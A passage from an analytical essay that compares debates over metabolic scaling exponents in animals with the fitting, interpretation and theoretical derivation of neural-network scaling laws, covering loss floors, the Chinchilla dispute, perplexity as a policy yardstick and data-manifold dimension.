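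The accounts differ most over how to treat several derivations that reach the same exponent. By Craver's standard the derivations are rivals, and the right one describes the animal's actual parts. For Batterman and Rice, their agreement could be part of the explanation. I think whether it is depends on what the derivations have in common. The two network models share the geometry of delivery through a three-dimensional body, so their agreement is some evidence that the branching pattern is unimportant. McMahon's derivation from buckling limbs shares only the exponent with them, so its agreement is not evidence about networks.

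### Six tests from the animal dispute

The dispute over metabolic scaling in animals suggests six tests for any derivation of a scaling exponent. Each comes from a case where a derivation or a fit fell short.

1. The pattern fits better than rival curves do. In mammals a bent curve described the data better than a straight line, so both 2/3 and 3/4 were averages of a changing slope.
2. The premises do not already contain the exponent. The allometric cascade added up processes whose exponents were inputs, and West and Brown object that it gave no reason why most of them cluster around 3/4.
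3. Researchers can measure the inputs independently of the outcome. Kolokotrones and colleagues repaired the vessel-network model by moving the change from wide to narrow vessels, and they kept the position that fitted the metabolic data.
4. The model predicts more than the exponent, for example the curvature, the prefactor or related traits. The vessel-network model did predict a bend, but in the wrong direction.
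5. Changing an input moves the exponent as predicted. A fixed network of vessels does not obviously explain why mammals have a higher exponent during hard exercise than in the cold.
6. The evidence excludes rivals that give the same exponent. McMahon derived 3/4 from the way limbs buckle, so a measured exponent near 3/4 could not show that blood vessels were the cause.

A derivation whose premises already contain the exponent does not explain it, however well it fits the data, whereas a model that gets the curvature wrong may only need a correction. The philosophers would disagree about how much each test matters. Independent measurement is central for Craver and a predicted response to change is central for Woodward, while Batterman and Rice could tolerate rival models that share the feature that matters. No derivation of the animal exponent has passed all six tests, because nobody has yet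 excluded the competitors.

### Idealised organisms and real variation

A model can fail a test because it is wrong or because it is idealised, and biologists disagree about how much mismatch with the data to accept. Glazier describes this as a conflict between "Newtonian" and "Darwinian" approaches. The Newtonian approach looks for one physical law with one main cause and treats variation as secondary. The Darwinian approach starts from the variation and attributes it to several causes, whose importance changes with an organism's state and surroundings, within limits set by physical constraints.

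West and Brown had defended the Newtonian side eighteen years earlier. They conceded that biology may never have laws that allow precise calculations of detailed phenomena. But they thought theorists could construct an idealised organism, calculate its average properties, and attribute real organisms' departures from it to local conditions or evolutionary history. They also complained that rival models addressed almost nothing except the metabolic rate of mammals, whereas their own theory made predictions about growth, the dimensions of aortas and tree trunks, and the number of trees of each size in a forest.

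The best evidence for the supply-network theory may be a prediction about cells. In living mammals, metabolic rate per cell falls with body mass, roughly as the −1/4 power. According to the theory, cells grown in a dish should all reach the same rate, about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ watts, whatever animal they came from, because the supply network no longer limits them. West and Brown report that cultured cells generally do. The rates in the body and in the dish are equal at a body mass of about 1 gram, near that of the smallest shrew. On this account, a cell from a 70-kilogram person would use about 16 times as much power in a dish as in the body.

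Moving a cell into a dish is close to the kind of intervention Woodward describes, and the result suggests that the body limits its cells' metabolism. The result does not show that the vessels are the cause, because a cell in a dish is also free of the body's hormones and its need to get rid of heat.

Glazier rejects the claim that 3/4 holds across all life. Average metabolic rate per gram varies less than a hundredfold among groups of organisms spanning about 14 powers of ten in body mass, whereas a single 3/4 law would make it vary about 3,200-fold. Glazier also rejects the weaker claim that 3/4 is an optimum around which species scatter. In a survey by Robert Peters, 51 per cent of the exponents lay outside the range 0.7 to 0.8, and Glazier argues that species with suboptimal exponents should have died out. The extinction argument is less convincing, since a species can survive with a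 slightly suboptimal trait.

Every idealised model leaves something out, so variation alone does not refute it. A better test is whether the theory predicts the size and direction of the departures. Galileo's constant acceleration is only approximately true because gravity weakens with height, but Newton's theory predicts the change, which is about 0.003 per cent over a fall of 100 metres. In the vessel-network model, finite size raises the slope from 0.75 to about 0.93 for a shrew, but the measured slope for small mammals is below 0.75.

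A general appeal to corrections can hide this kind of failure. West and Brown write that metabolic rate becomes proportional to mass as animals get smaller, so the slope should get steeper. Later in the same article, they say that the lower exponents measured in small mammals, which mean a shallower slope, agree qualitatively with the theory.

The Darwinian approach has the opposite weakness. A theory with many possible causes can fit almost any exponent after the fact, so its proponents have to specify in advance which cause will dominate and how far the exponent will move. Glazier proposes experiments that could help, such as manipulating resource supply and demand separately, or selectively breeding animals for one or the other.

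### When a fitted curve is enough

Many uses of a scaling law need no explanation. Altmann lists summarising data, estimating the probability of unobserved events, and making theoretical calculations easier. If zoologists discovered a new mammal weighing 1 kilogram, the fitted line would give a reasonable estimate of its basal metabolic rate whichever theory is right, because researchers have measured many lighter and heavier species. The estimate would be an average, and the animal's actual rate could be far from it. Altmann also cautions that fitting a function to one data set does not show that the relation holds generally or explain its origin.

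We have much less reason to trust the fitted line beyond the measured range. For the invented energy budget above, R = 3·M^(2/3) + M, the power law fitted between 10 grams and 100 kilograms is 4.46·M^0.759. At 10 tonnes, the budget gives about 11,400 watts, but the power law gives about 4,800.

A more elaborate fit may not extrapolate reliably either. The formula 2·M^0.6 + 2·M^0.9 matched the same budget closely within that range, but it gives about 8,500 watts at 10 tonnes.

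A tested explanation can justify extending a trend beyond the data, because it identifies what has to stay the same for the trend to continue. It may also indicate where the trend should end, which a fitted line alone does not. In the vessel-network model, for instance, the 3/4 exponent comes from pulses in large arteries, so the exponent should change in animals too small to have a pulse.

Even within the measured range of sizes, a fit can fail when conditions change. Amphipods living with fish predators have a lower exponent than those in springs without fish, so a line fitted to the fish-free populations would give misleading predictions for amphipods of the same size living with predators. Glazier therefore warns against correcting for body size with a standard 3/4 power. Glazier also notes that doctors face the same difficulty with drug doses, because the exponent for how fast people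 metabolise a drug depends on their age and on the drug.

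## What exponent do neural networks follow?

Published exponents for language models range from below 0.1 to above 0.35. In relative terms, that range is far wider than the gap between 2/3 and 3/4 that divided biologists. Much of the variation comes from which formula researchers choose and how they fit it. The same set of trained networks gives 0.27 under one common formula and 0.13 under another.

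### From a ladder of models to an exponent

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) divides the measurement into four stages. A team fixes a recipe, which sets the architecture, training settings and mix of text for each model size. It then trains a family of models of different sizes, known as a scaling ladder, measures each model's loss on text kept out of training, and fits a curve to the results.

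The usual choice is the formula with a floor, L = E + A/N^α_N + B/D^α_D, whose five unknowns are E, the prefactors A and B, and the two exponents. The best values can't be calculated directly, so a computer starts from a guess and adjusts the numbers until no small change improves the fit. This search can get stuck at a mediocre answer, so the standard procedure starts from thousands of guesses and keeps the best result. The procedure compares the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses and counts errors above 0.1 per cent in proportion to their size rather than their square, so that a few odd runs cannot dominate the fit as the elephant dominated the raw fit for mammals.

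The exponent also depends on the quantity the loss is plotted against. Suppose a developer increases N and D in proportion, and the loss above the floor falls as the 1/3 power of each. Compute is about 6ND, so N and D each grow as the square root of compute, and the loss above the floor falls as the 1/6 power of compute.

### What a floor does to the slope

Take an invented case in which the true loss is

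L = 1.7 + 4·x^(−0.25),

where x is some resource, such as parameters. The loss is 2.96 at x = 100, 2.10 at x = 10,000 and 1.83 at x = 1,000,000. A researcher who ignores the floor and draws a straight line on a log-log plot gets an exponent of about 0.075 over the first two factors of ten and 0.030 over the next two. The true exponent is 0.25 throughout.

The first line fits reasonably well within its range. At x = 1,000 it is only 3.5 per cent too high. But extended to x = 1,000,000, it gives a loss of 1.49, which is impossible because it is below the floor.

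Including a floor helps only if its estimated value is about right. Each curve in the table passes through the same two losses, at x = 100 and x = 10,000.

| Assumed floor | Exponent | Loss at x = 1,000 | Loss at x = 1,000,000 | Growth in x that cuts the loss from 2.1 to 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 2.50 | 1.49 | 8-fold |
| 1.5 | 0.19 | 2.44 | 1.75 | 36-fold |
| 1.7 (true) | 0.25 | 2.41 | 1.83 | 256-fold |
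| 1.9 | 0.36 | 2.36 | 1.94 | Impossible |

Many precise runs between the two ends would rule out the worst of these curves. The remaining uncertainty matters because, as the last column shows, small differences within the measured range become very large differences in the resources needed for the next improvement.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a parameter exponent of 0.076, which they fitted using a formula with no separate term for a loss floor. If the true exponent is 0.25 and the loss has a floor, fitting such a formula can produce an exponent that small, but this does not prove that a floor was responsible.

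### How to divide the compute

The best-known dispute over neural scaling laws was about how to divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into a larger model, with the best N growing roughly as the 0.73 power of compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only about 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. They followed this rule to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Their formula, the additive one above, took the model's name and became the field's default.

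Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on differences in how the two groups lowered the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, during training. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024 that found other causes. Pearce and Song traced the disagreement to how Kaplan's group counted parameters. Porian and colleagues traced it to how operations in a network's last layer were counted, to the warm-up period at the start of training, and to the tuning of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters.

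Kaplan's group left embeddings out of N. These are the rows of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, that a language model stores in a table. In an invented example with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a small model might have 25 million parameters in the table and 25 million elsewhere, while a large one might have 200 million in the table and 6.4 billion elsewhere. The large model is about 130 times the size of the small one with embeddings counted, and 256 times without them. If the best total size grew as the 0.50 power of compute, leaving out the embeddings would give an exponent of about 0.57, which is closer to Kaplan's figure.

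Hoffmann's group estimated the best division of compute in three ways, and the third, which fitted the five-parameter formula, disagreed with the other two. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the reported formula did not fit them. Its confidence intervals would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but the group had probably done fewer than 500. An interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so these were about 35 times too narrow.

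Besiroglu and colleagues found that the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer, and that the paper had rounded its estimates enough to bias the predictions. A corrected fit agreed with the other two methods. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) reports that the correction also raised the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.37. Halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text at an exponent of 0.28 and about 6.5 times as much at 0.37.

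The advice about dividing compute has held up better than the exponents. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tests the original method and results under various changes and confirms the advice. This makes sense, because one can find the best size without the formula, by training several models of different sizes on the same compute budget and picking the one with the lowest loss. The floor adds the same amount to each model's loss, so it doesn't change which size is best. But an error in estimating the floor causes an error in the exponent.

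### Fits that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

The faults in the Chinchilla fit were not unusual. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in formula, training set-up, evaluation and curve fitting could lead to significantly different conclusions. Many papers also left out details needed to reproduce the work.

Better reporting would not remove the whole difficulty, because quite different curves can fit the same ladder. Mlodozeniec and Frei call this a Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman used for data that support several conflicting models equally well. They fitted four published ladders in the standard way, searched for other curves that fitted each ladder at least as well, and compared the curves' predictions at up to 300 times the largest training run. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between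 such curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder.

Some of that spread arises because researchers did not find the best fit to their data. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote a program that divides the space of possible fits into boxes and calculates the lowest error that any fit in each box could achieve. It discards every box that cannot beat the best fit found so far, so the remaining boxes must contain the best fit. The errors of the standard fits were between 2 and 180 per cent above the minimum.

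But a better search still leaves the fit uncertain. On an artificial ladder, two curves whose errors were both within 1 per cent of the minimum differed 75-fold in the compute they implied. As in the table above, a change in the floor can be offset by a change in the exponent, but a real fit has five adjustable numbers instead of three. A single published exponent does not show this uncertainty, and a confidence interval based on one best fit may not show it either.

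### One power law, two coupled ones or a curve

Biologists found that the straight line fitted to mammals' metabolic rates averaged over a changing slope. Neural network researchers have run a similar check on the additive formula, which assumes that the benefit of extra parameters does not depend on how much data the model is trained on.

Videau and colleagues, at Meta, tested this assumption on two ladders. The first, Farseer, has 404 runs with 25 model sizes between 100 million and 6.4 billion parameters. The second, their own SK-Grid, has 134. They estimated slopes directly from neighbouring runs, without assuming a formula. Throughout the first ladder, enlarging the model helped more when it had more data to learn from, which the additive formula rules out. They proposed adding one exponent, k:

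L = E + (A/N^p + B/D^q)^k.

If k is 1, this is the additive formula. Kaplan's formula is a special case with no floor and q equal to 1. When data are plentiful, the loss above the floor falls as N^(−pk), so pk corresponds to α_N, and qk corresponds to α_D. The table gives pk and qk for the coupled formula, calculated from the fitted values.

| Ladder | Formula | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Floor |
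|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Additive | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Farseer | Coupled | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| SK-Grid | Additive | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1.75 |
| SK-Grid | Coupled | 0.23 | 0.20 | 1.14 |

Changing the formula roughly halves the Farseer exponents and nearly removes the floor. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the floor is zero, because none of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so they cannot distinguish a constant floor from a term that is still falling slowly. The two formulas are hard to tell apart within the range of the data. On Farseer, the additive formula explains 99.5 per cent of the variation among held-out runs and the coupled one 99.8 per cent, a gain as slight as the one biologists got from the extra term for mammals.

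The difference between the formulas shows up outside the fitted range. For SK-Grid models larger than any in the fit, and trained on more data, the average error falls from 5.2 per cent with the additive formula to 0.7 per cent with the coupled one. That is good evidence for the coupling, but the evidence from other datasets is weaker. On the equivalent Farseer runs, the error falls only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent. On Hoffmann's original measurements, k is much closer to 1, and the two formulas predict about equally well.

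A plain power law also predicts well if the developer keeps the number of tokens per parameter fixed. Videau and colleagues grouped the Farseer runs by tokens per parameter, held out the eight runs that used the most compute in each of 14 groups, and predicted them from the rest. A power of compute plus a floor, fitted separately to each group, had an average error of 1.0 per cent, compared with 0.6 for a single coupled formula and 2.3 for a single additive one. For groups with 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, the separate power laws were the most accurate, with an average error of 0.8 per cent.

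Because loss changes slowly with compute, these small errors in loss correspond to much larger errors in compute. Where the local slope is 0.05, an error of 3.5 per cent in the loss, which the additive formula gave in those middle groups, corresponds to a twofold error in compute. The test runs also used far less compute than the models people build. Chinchilla used about 140 times as much as the largest run in the Farseer ladder.

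In the coupled fits, the best number of tokens per parameter changes with compute, contrary to the rule that it stays at 20. On Farseer, it falls by nearly 30 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute, as estimated from the measured slopes. On SK-Grid, the fitted formula implies that it rises. Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction depends on the data and the architecture.

Liu and Gore instead argue that the exponents for parameters and data are both exactly 1/3 in all current language models, and they fit the Chinchilla and Farseer losses well with the exponents fixed at that value. These fits are weak support, though, because parameter exponents of 0.27 and 0.13 also fit the Farseer losses. Liu and Gore also excluded the Chinchilla runs with the least data, which do not follow the 1/3 law, because they say the law holds only for well-trained models. They may be right, but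 physiologists gave a similar reason for excluding animals that had not fasted, and that exclusion also changed the exponent.

Some scaling curves may not have a single exponent. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) cites work by Caballero and colleagues (2023) in which curves break, bend late or even reverse, and therefore specifies the resource, loss and range for every exponent.

Small image-recognition networks, which take little compute to retrain, give steeper slopes, but their exponents are also disputed. Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, found exponents of about 0.5 for both network width and data, each measured while the other was scarce. They could not reproduce the exponent of 1.0 that Bahri and colleagues reported for similar conditions, and suggested that different learning rates and starting values might explain the gap.

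They also measured the number of independent directions in which each network was learning. Widening the network increased that number, while giving a small network more data reduced it. The exponent was the same in both cases, so we cannot infer the mechanism from it, just as we cannot infer the mechanism of metabolic scaling from the exponent 3/4.

### What the loss measures

Like basal metabolic rates, losses are comparable only when measured under the same conventions. Loss depends on the test text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A model with a loss of 2.0 per token, whose tokens average four characters, has a loss of 0.5 per character. A model that predicts equally well but whose tokens average five characters has a loss of 2.5 per token. Using a different tokenizer for a whole series of models changes only the prefactor, but switching tokenizers partway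 through the series distorts the slope.

Comparison is even harder when models are trained on different data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. They judged that no single test text would compare these models fairly, so they used scores on ten relatively easy benchmarks, although these are noisier.

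These conventions became a policy question in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for AI developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would agree on limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the model were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

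OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight segments to these losses against release date. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

This break is in a trend over time, so it does not give a scaling exponent. A developer may change the compute, the data and the training method together between releases, so a faster fall could mean a steeper scaling law, better data or methods, or more compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reports concerns that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the shape of the graph might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is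 an artefact but notes that the sample of code was small.

The same figures show that models with similar loss can differ greatly in ability. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which reasons at length before it answers. Their losses were about equal, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that rewards a model for good results on tasks. Loss measures only the first stage, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text.

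In late November, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated the size of this effect for models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those trained to reason at length, capability at a given perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as capability at their frontier, with an interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' models. If it does, about half of recent progress would not show up in the loss, and even a theory that derived the loss exponent exactly would explain little of that half.

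Basal metabolic rate has the same limit, since it is a poor guide to an animal's metabolic rate at full effort, but biologists can measure both rates in watts. Capability indexes have no natural zero, so the exponent of a power law fitted to one would depend on where the index's makers put the zero.

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One drawback, Lorica reports, is that a cap on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

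A limit on pre-training perplexity would also give developers a reason to game it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the limit as one measure among several, but they note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. That model would have a high loss on ordinary text because it would give almost no probability to any word containing Z.

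## Deriving the exponent from the geometry of the data

A loss exponent that depends on the fitting formula is a poor target for a theory, because there could be some support for derivations of quite different numbers. A derivation is easier to test if it links the exponent to something researchers can measure without looking at the loss. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed using the intrinsic dimension of the data, d, and predicted an exponent of about 4/d.

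### From cells to an exponent

A black-and-white picture with 1,000 pixels is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and most points in that space look like static. Pictures of one face in different light and from different angles lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold, where a few numbers specify a position. The number needed is the manifold's dimension, d. Sharma and Kaplan conjecture that a trained network maps its data onto such a manifold, and that a larger network divides it more finely.

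Suppose the manifold is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and a network with N parameters divides it into N equal cells with sides of length s. The cells fill the cube, so N·s^d = 1 and

s = N^(−1/d).

Within each cell the network approximates the true function by a flat piece, which is a straight line in one dimension and a plane in two. A smooth function curves away from a flat piece by an amount that grows as the square of the distance. The error is therefore proportional to s², and the loss, which is the squared error, to s⁴:

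L ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d).

If each cell held a single constant value instead of a flat piece, the error would be proportional to s and the exponent would be 2/d.

With d = 4, the exponent is 1, so doubling N halves the loss. With d = 50, it is 0.08, and halving the loss takes about 5,800 (2^12.5) times as many parameters.

Two more steps connect the cube to real networks. Many networks are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged (ReLU units), so they compute functions made of flat pieces. The pieces can far outnumber the parameters, but the network cannot adjust them all independently, so Sharma and Kaplan take N as the effective number of cells. The exponent is the same for a language model's loss, which is not a squared error, because for small errors the part of the loss above the floor is proportional to the squared error in the probabilities.

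The argument also suggests why power laws hold over such a wide range of network sizes. With d = 50, making the cells half as wide takes about 10^15 times as many parameters, so a network can grow enormously before it runs out of detail to resolve.

### Measuring the dimension

Sharma and Kaplan wrote that their theory would be "tautological" for real data if nobody could measure d independently. To measure it, they use the distances from each data point to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a given distance grows as the d-th power of that distance. The chance that the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first is therefore μ^(−d). On a surface (d = 2), the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points. When d = 10, this is true for only about one point in a thousand.

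They applied the method to the activations of a network's last hidden layer, the numbers that layer produces as the network processes data. On artificial data of known dimension, the method was fairly accurate up to about d = 20. Above that, it usually underestimated the dimension.

### Tests where the dimension is known

The cleanest tests train student networks of various sizes to copy a teacher, which is a network with random parameters and a chosen number of inputs. The training data is noiseless and unlimited. Sharma and Kaplan used teachers with 2 to 19 inputs and found that 4/α for the students was close to the d they measured in the students' activations.

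The agreement is weaker if the number of inputs replaces the measured d, because the exponent is then about 5.5 divided by that number. Sharma and Kaplan suspected that random teachers do not use all their inputs fully. In a second experiment, with up to nine inputs, they kept only the teachers whose functions curved most strongly, and the 5.5 fell to 4.6. They also acknowledged that errors in measuring d might happen to favour the theory.

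Two further experiments tested the argument. The first changed the loss to the p-th power of the error. The same reasoning then gives an exponent of 2p/d, and the students' exponents followed this formula as p changed. The second added together the outputs of separate teachers, each with its own inputs. A network can learn such a sum one part at a time, so the exponent should depend only on the part with the most dimensions. For three teachers with three inputs each, the measured d was about 9, but 4/α stayed at about 3, as predicted.

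Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, including Sharma and Kaplan, found the same relation for training data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). As the dataset size D grows, the distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so this distance takes the place of the cell's side. In experiments with teacher networks of two to nine inputs, 4/α_D was close to the number of inputs.

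Random teachers are an easy test because their functions are smooth by construction. Particle physics provides a harder test in which d is still known. Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, trained networks to predict how likely a collision is to produce particles with given momenta. If n particles come out, the laws of motion leave d = 3n − 4 quantities free to vary. The training values come from calculations and contain almost no noise, so the floor is close to zero and does not distort the slope. The table gives the data exponents for their plain networks with a million parameters.

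| d | Number of processes | 4/d | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.72 and 2.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.23 to 1.93 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

The exponent falls as d rises, which is good evidence that dimension matters. But 4/d gives the wrong value for most processes, and 8/d is much closer for d = 8 and d = 11. The derivation would give 8/d if the network fitted a cubic curve in each cell instead of a flat piece, though nobody predicted 8/d beforehand. Bahl and colleagues say that networks can often capture some of the curvature around each training point.

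For one process with d = 8, Bahl and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.94 from two small training runs that took less than four minutes. From this they correctly predicted that about 17,000 examples would bring the loss down to 0.001. With an exponent of 4/d, they would have predicted 560,000.

### Images and text

For real data, d is unknown, and the data may not lie on a smooth manifold, or on any manifold. Sharma and Kaplan trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found that 4/α matched the measured d quite well. The test was imperfect because even the smallest networks did better on their training images than on new ones, a case the theory does not cover. Bahri and colleagues tested more datasets and a larger architecture, and described the relation on standard image data as "less clear".

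The theory is harder to test on text. The exponent of 0.076 for language models gives 4/α ≈ 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured d in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Using the activations at the last token of 10,000 different texts, they found a d above 90, but using those at the 1,024 tokens of a single passage, they found about 7. They concluded that the manifold may look different at different scales, in which case one number cannot describe it. The first layer's activations gave a d between 50 and 80, a range that includes 53, but they did not use this result because those activations do not represent what the model needs to predict the next token.

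Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, got a different d and used a different formula. They proved bounds for transformers, the architecture of most language models, and these bounds suggest exponents of 2/d for model size and 2/(2 + d) for data. Then they trained models with 125 million parameters on web text, database code and simple stories. The data exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, within 0.02 of the values predicted from the measured d. The stories had the lowest d and the highest exponent, as the theory predicts.

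This is the best match for text so far, but the exponents cover such a narrow range that guessing 0.125 for all three datasets would have been wrong by at most 0.025. The formula did less well for model size, as Havrilla and Liao acknowledge.

Havrilla and Liao estimated d for a large mixed collection of text at about 16 with a model of 410 million parameters and 20 with one of 12.8 billion, far below Sharma and Kaplan's figure of more than 90 for GPT-2. The two groups used different estimators and sampled different tokens. Sharma and Kaplan had tried a version of the estimator that Havrilla and Liao later used, and thought it probably gave too low a value in the later layers of GPT-2.

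### A lower bound on the exponent

Sharma and Kaplan present 4/d as a lower bound on α, because the cell argument limits how large the loss can be for any smooth function, and a function with a simple structure may be much easier to learn. They expect α to equal 4/d only when the function has no special structure. For GPT-2, d is 90, so the bound is 0.044, and the measured exponent of 0.076 satisfies it. They admit that finding α close to 4/d would have been more exciting, and that they do not know why they did not.

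The bound follows from the derivation, so it was not added later to save the theory. In the experiment with added teachers, where the researchers knew the structure in advance, the theory gave the correct exponent even though that exponent was three times 4/d. Nobody has identified such separate parts in text.

Without such knowledge, the bound excludes very little. Only an exponent below the bound can violate it, and the bound approaches zero as d grows, until it requires only that the loss fall. The usual estimator underestimates large d, so the true d of GPT-2's data may be well above 90, which would make the bound even weaker.

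Whether the language models satisfy the bound also depends on choices unrelated to the theory. If d is between 16 and 20, as Havrilla and Liao found, the bound lies between 0.20 and 0.26. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 is then far too low, but Hoffmann's 0.34 is high enough. For the Farseer series of models, the parameter exponent would satisfy the bound under the additive formula (0.27) but not under the coupled formula (0.13).

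Even a clear violation has several possible explanations. One of the two particle processes with d = 2 has an exponent of 1.72, below the bound of 2. Bahl and colleagues suggest that the function in that process has sharp peaks, which flat pieces fit badly. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, cite a one-dimensional problem in which the exponent was 1 and the predicted value 4. An error in measuring d is unlikely in one dimension, so either the function was not smooth enough or training did not find the best fit. A fair test has to establish d, the smoothness of the function and the quality of training before anyone looks at the exponent. So far researchers have come close to this only with artificial teachers and particle collisions.

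### Four regimes

The cell argument assumes that one resource is scarce and the other practically unlimited. Bahri and colleagues considered how the loss behaves in each combination.

| Resource that grows | Other resource | Regime | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Small network | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Network width | Small dataset | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Training data | Very large network | Resolution-limited | About 4/d |
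| Parameters | Very large dataset | Resolution-limited | About 4/d |

In the resolution-limited regimes, adding more of the scarce resource divides the manifold more finely. The variance-limited regimes are those where the growing resource is already plentiful. For example, when a small network has plenty of data, adding more only reduces the effect of which examples happened to be in the training set. The variance of an average over D examples falls as 1/D, so the loss approaches its limit for that network with an exponent of 1. Similarly, making a network wider when data are scarce reduces the effect of its random starting values, and neither argument depends on the geometry of the data.

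Bahri and colleagues found exponents close to 1 for several image datasets, architectures and loss functions. One set of experiments used networks of about a thousand parameters, and the other used about a hundred training examples. Nikolaou and colleagues could not reproduce this value, so it may hold only for certain ways of training.

Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, point out that a model shows both kinds of scaling at once, with a resolution-limited exponent for its scarce resource and a variance-limited exponent for its plentiful one. The word "regime" can therefore mislead, because the model does not pass from one kind of scaling to the other. The paper also shows that a network's limited size can begin to slow its gains from data long before there are as many examples as parameters.

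Bahri and colleagues proved only that the exponent for resolution-limited scaling is at least 1/d, provided the functions involved do not change too abruptly. They expect 4/d in general, but that value requires smoother functions and pieces that follow the functions' slope.

### Kernel spectra

Bahri and colleagues also derived the resolution-limited exponent for linear models, where the full calculation is possible. A linear model predicts by adding up a fixed set of features, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. Its kernel measures how similar the features of two inputs are, and splits the data into independent components of different sizes. The kernel spectrum lists these sizes from largest to smallest.

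Suppose that component i has size i^(−(1+α)), and that a model trained on D examples learns roughly the D largest components and misses the rest. The loss is then the sum of the sizes of the missed components:

L ∝ Σ i^(−(1+α)) for all i > D, which is about D^(−α)/α.

With α = 0.5, the missed tail adds up to about 0.2 after 100 examples and 0.02 after 10,000. The assumption that the model learns only the largest components is a simplification, but a more exact calculation using methods from statistical physics gives the same exponent. The exponent for the number of features is also α, because features and training examples are interchangeable in the equations.

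The calculation starts from a spectrum that falls as a power law and derives a loss that falls as a related power law. The allometric cascade in animals also has this weakness, because it too derives one power law from another. Bahri and colleagues tested this derivation on images of handwritten digits, using random networks to produce the features, and the loss exponents agreed well with those of the spectra. This supports the calculation from the spectrum's tail, but it doesn't explain why the spectrum follows a power law or why its exponent has the value it does.

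The exponent can be derived from geometry. Any function on a d-dimensional space can be written as a sum of waves, and the number of waves with a frequency below f grows as f^d, so the n-th wave in order of frequency has a frequency of about n^(1/d). If a kernel can be differentiated t times, its high-frequency waves have to be small, and its n-th component can be no larger than about n^(−(1+t/d)). If the spectrum falls no faster than this limit requires, the exponent is t/d. The exponent then depends on d, which is a premise of the derivation, and on t, which is a property of the kernel and so, in a very wide network, depends on the architecture.

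The same pattern recurs in the many other solvable linear models that Atanasov and colleagues review. Exponents other than 1 come from power laws already present in the covariance of the inputs, which determines the spectrum, and in the weights of the function to be learned. Bahri and colleagues avoided the second source by giving the teacher random weights, which made every component equally important on average, but real labels may depend on some components more than others.

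Very wide networks with suitable settings behave like linear models, so these results are relevant to deep learning. But a linear model's features stay fixed, while most networks learn their features during training. Bahri and colleagues found that features from trained networks gave noticeably better scaling than random ones, so a theory that assumes fixed features may give an exponent that is too low.

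### The six tests

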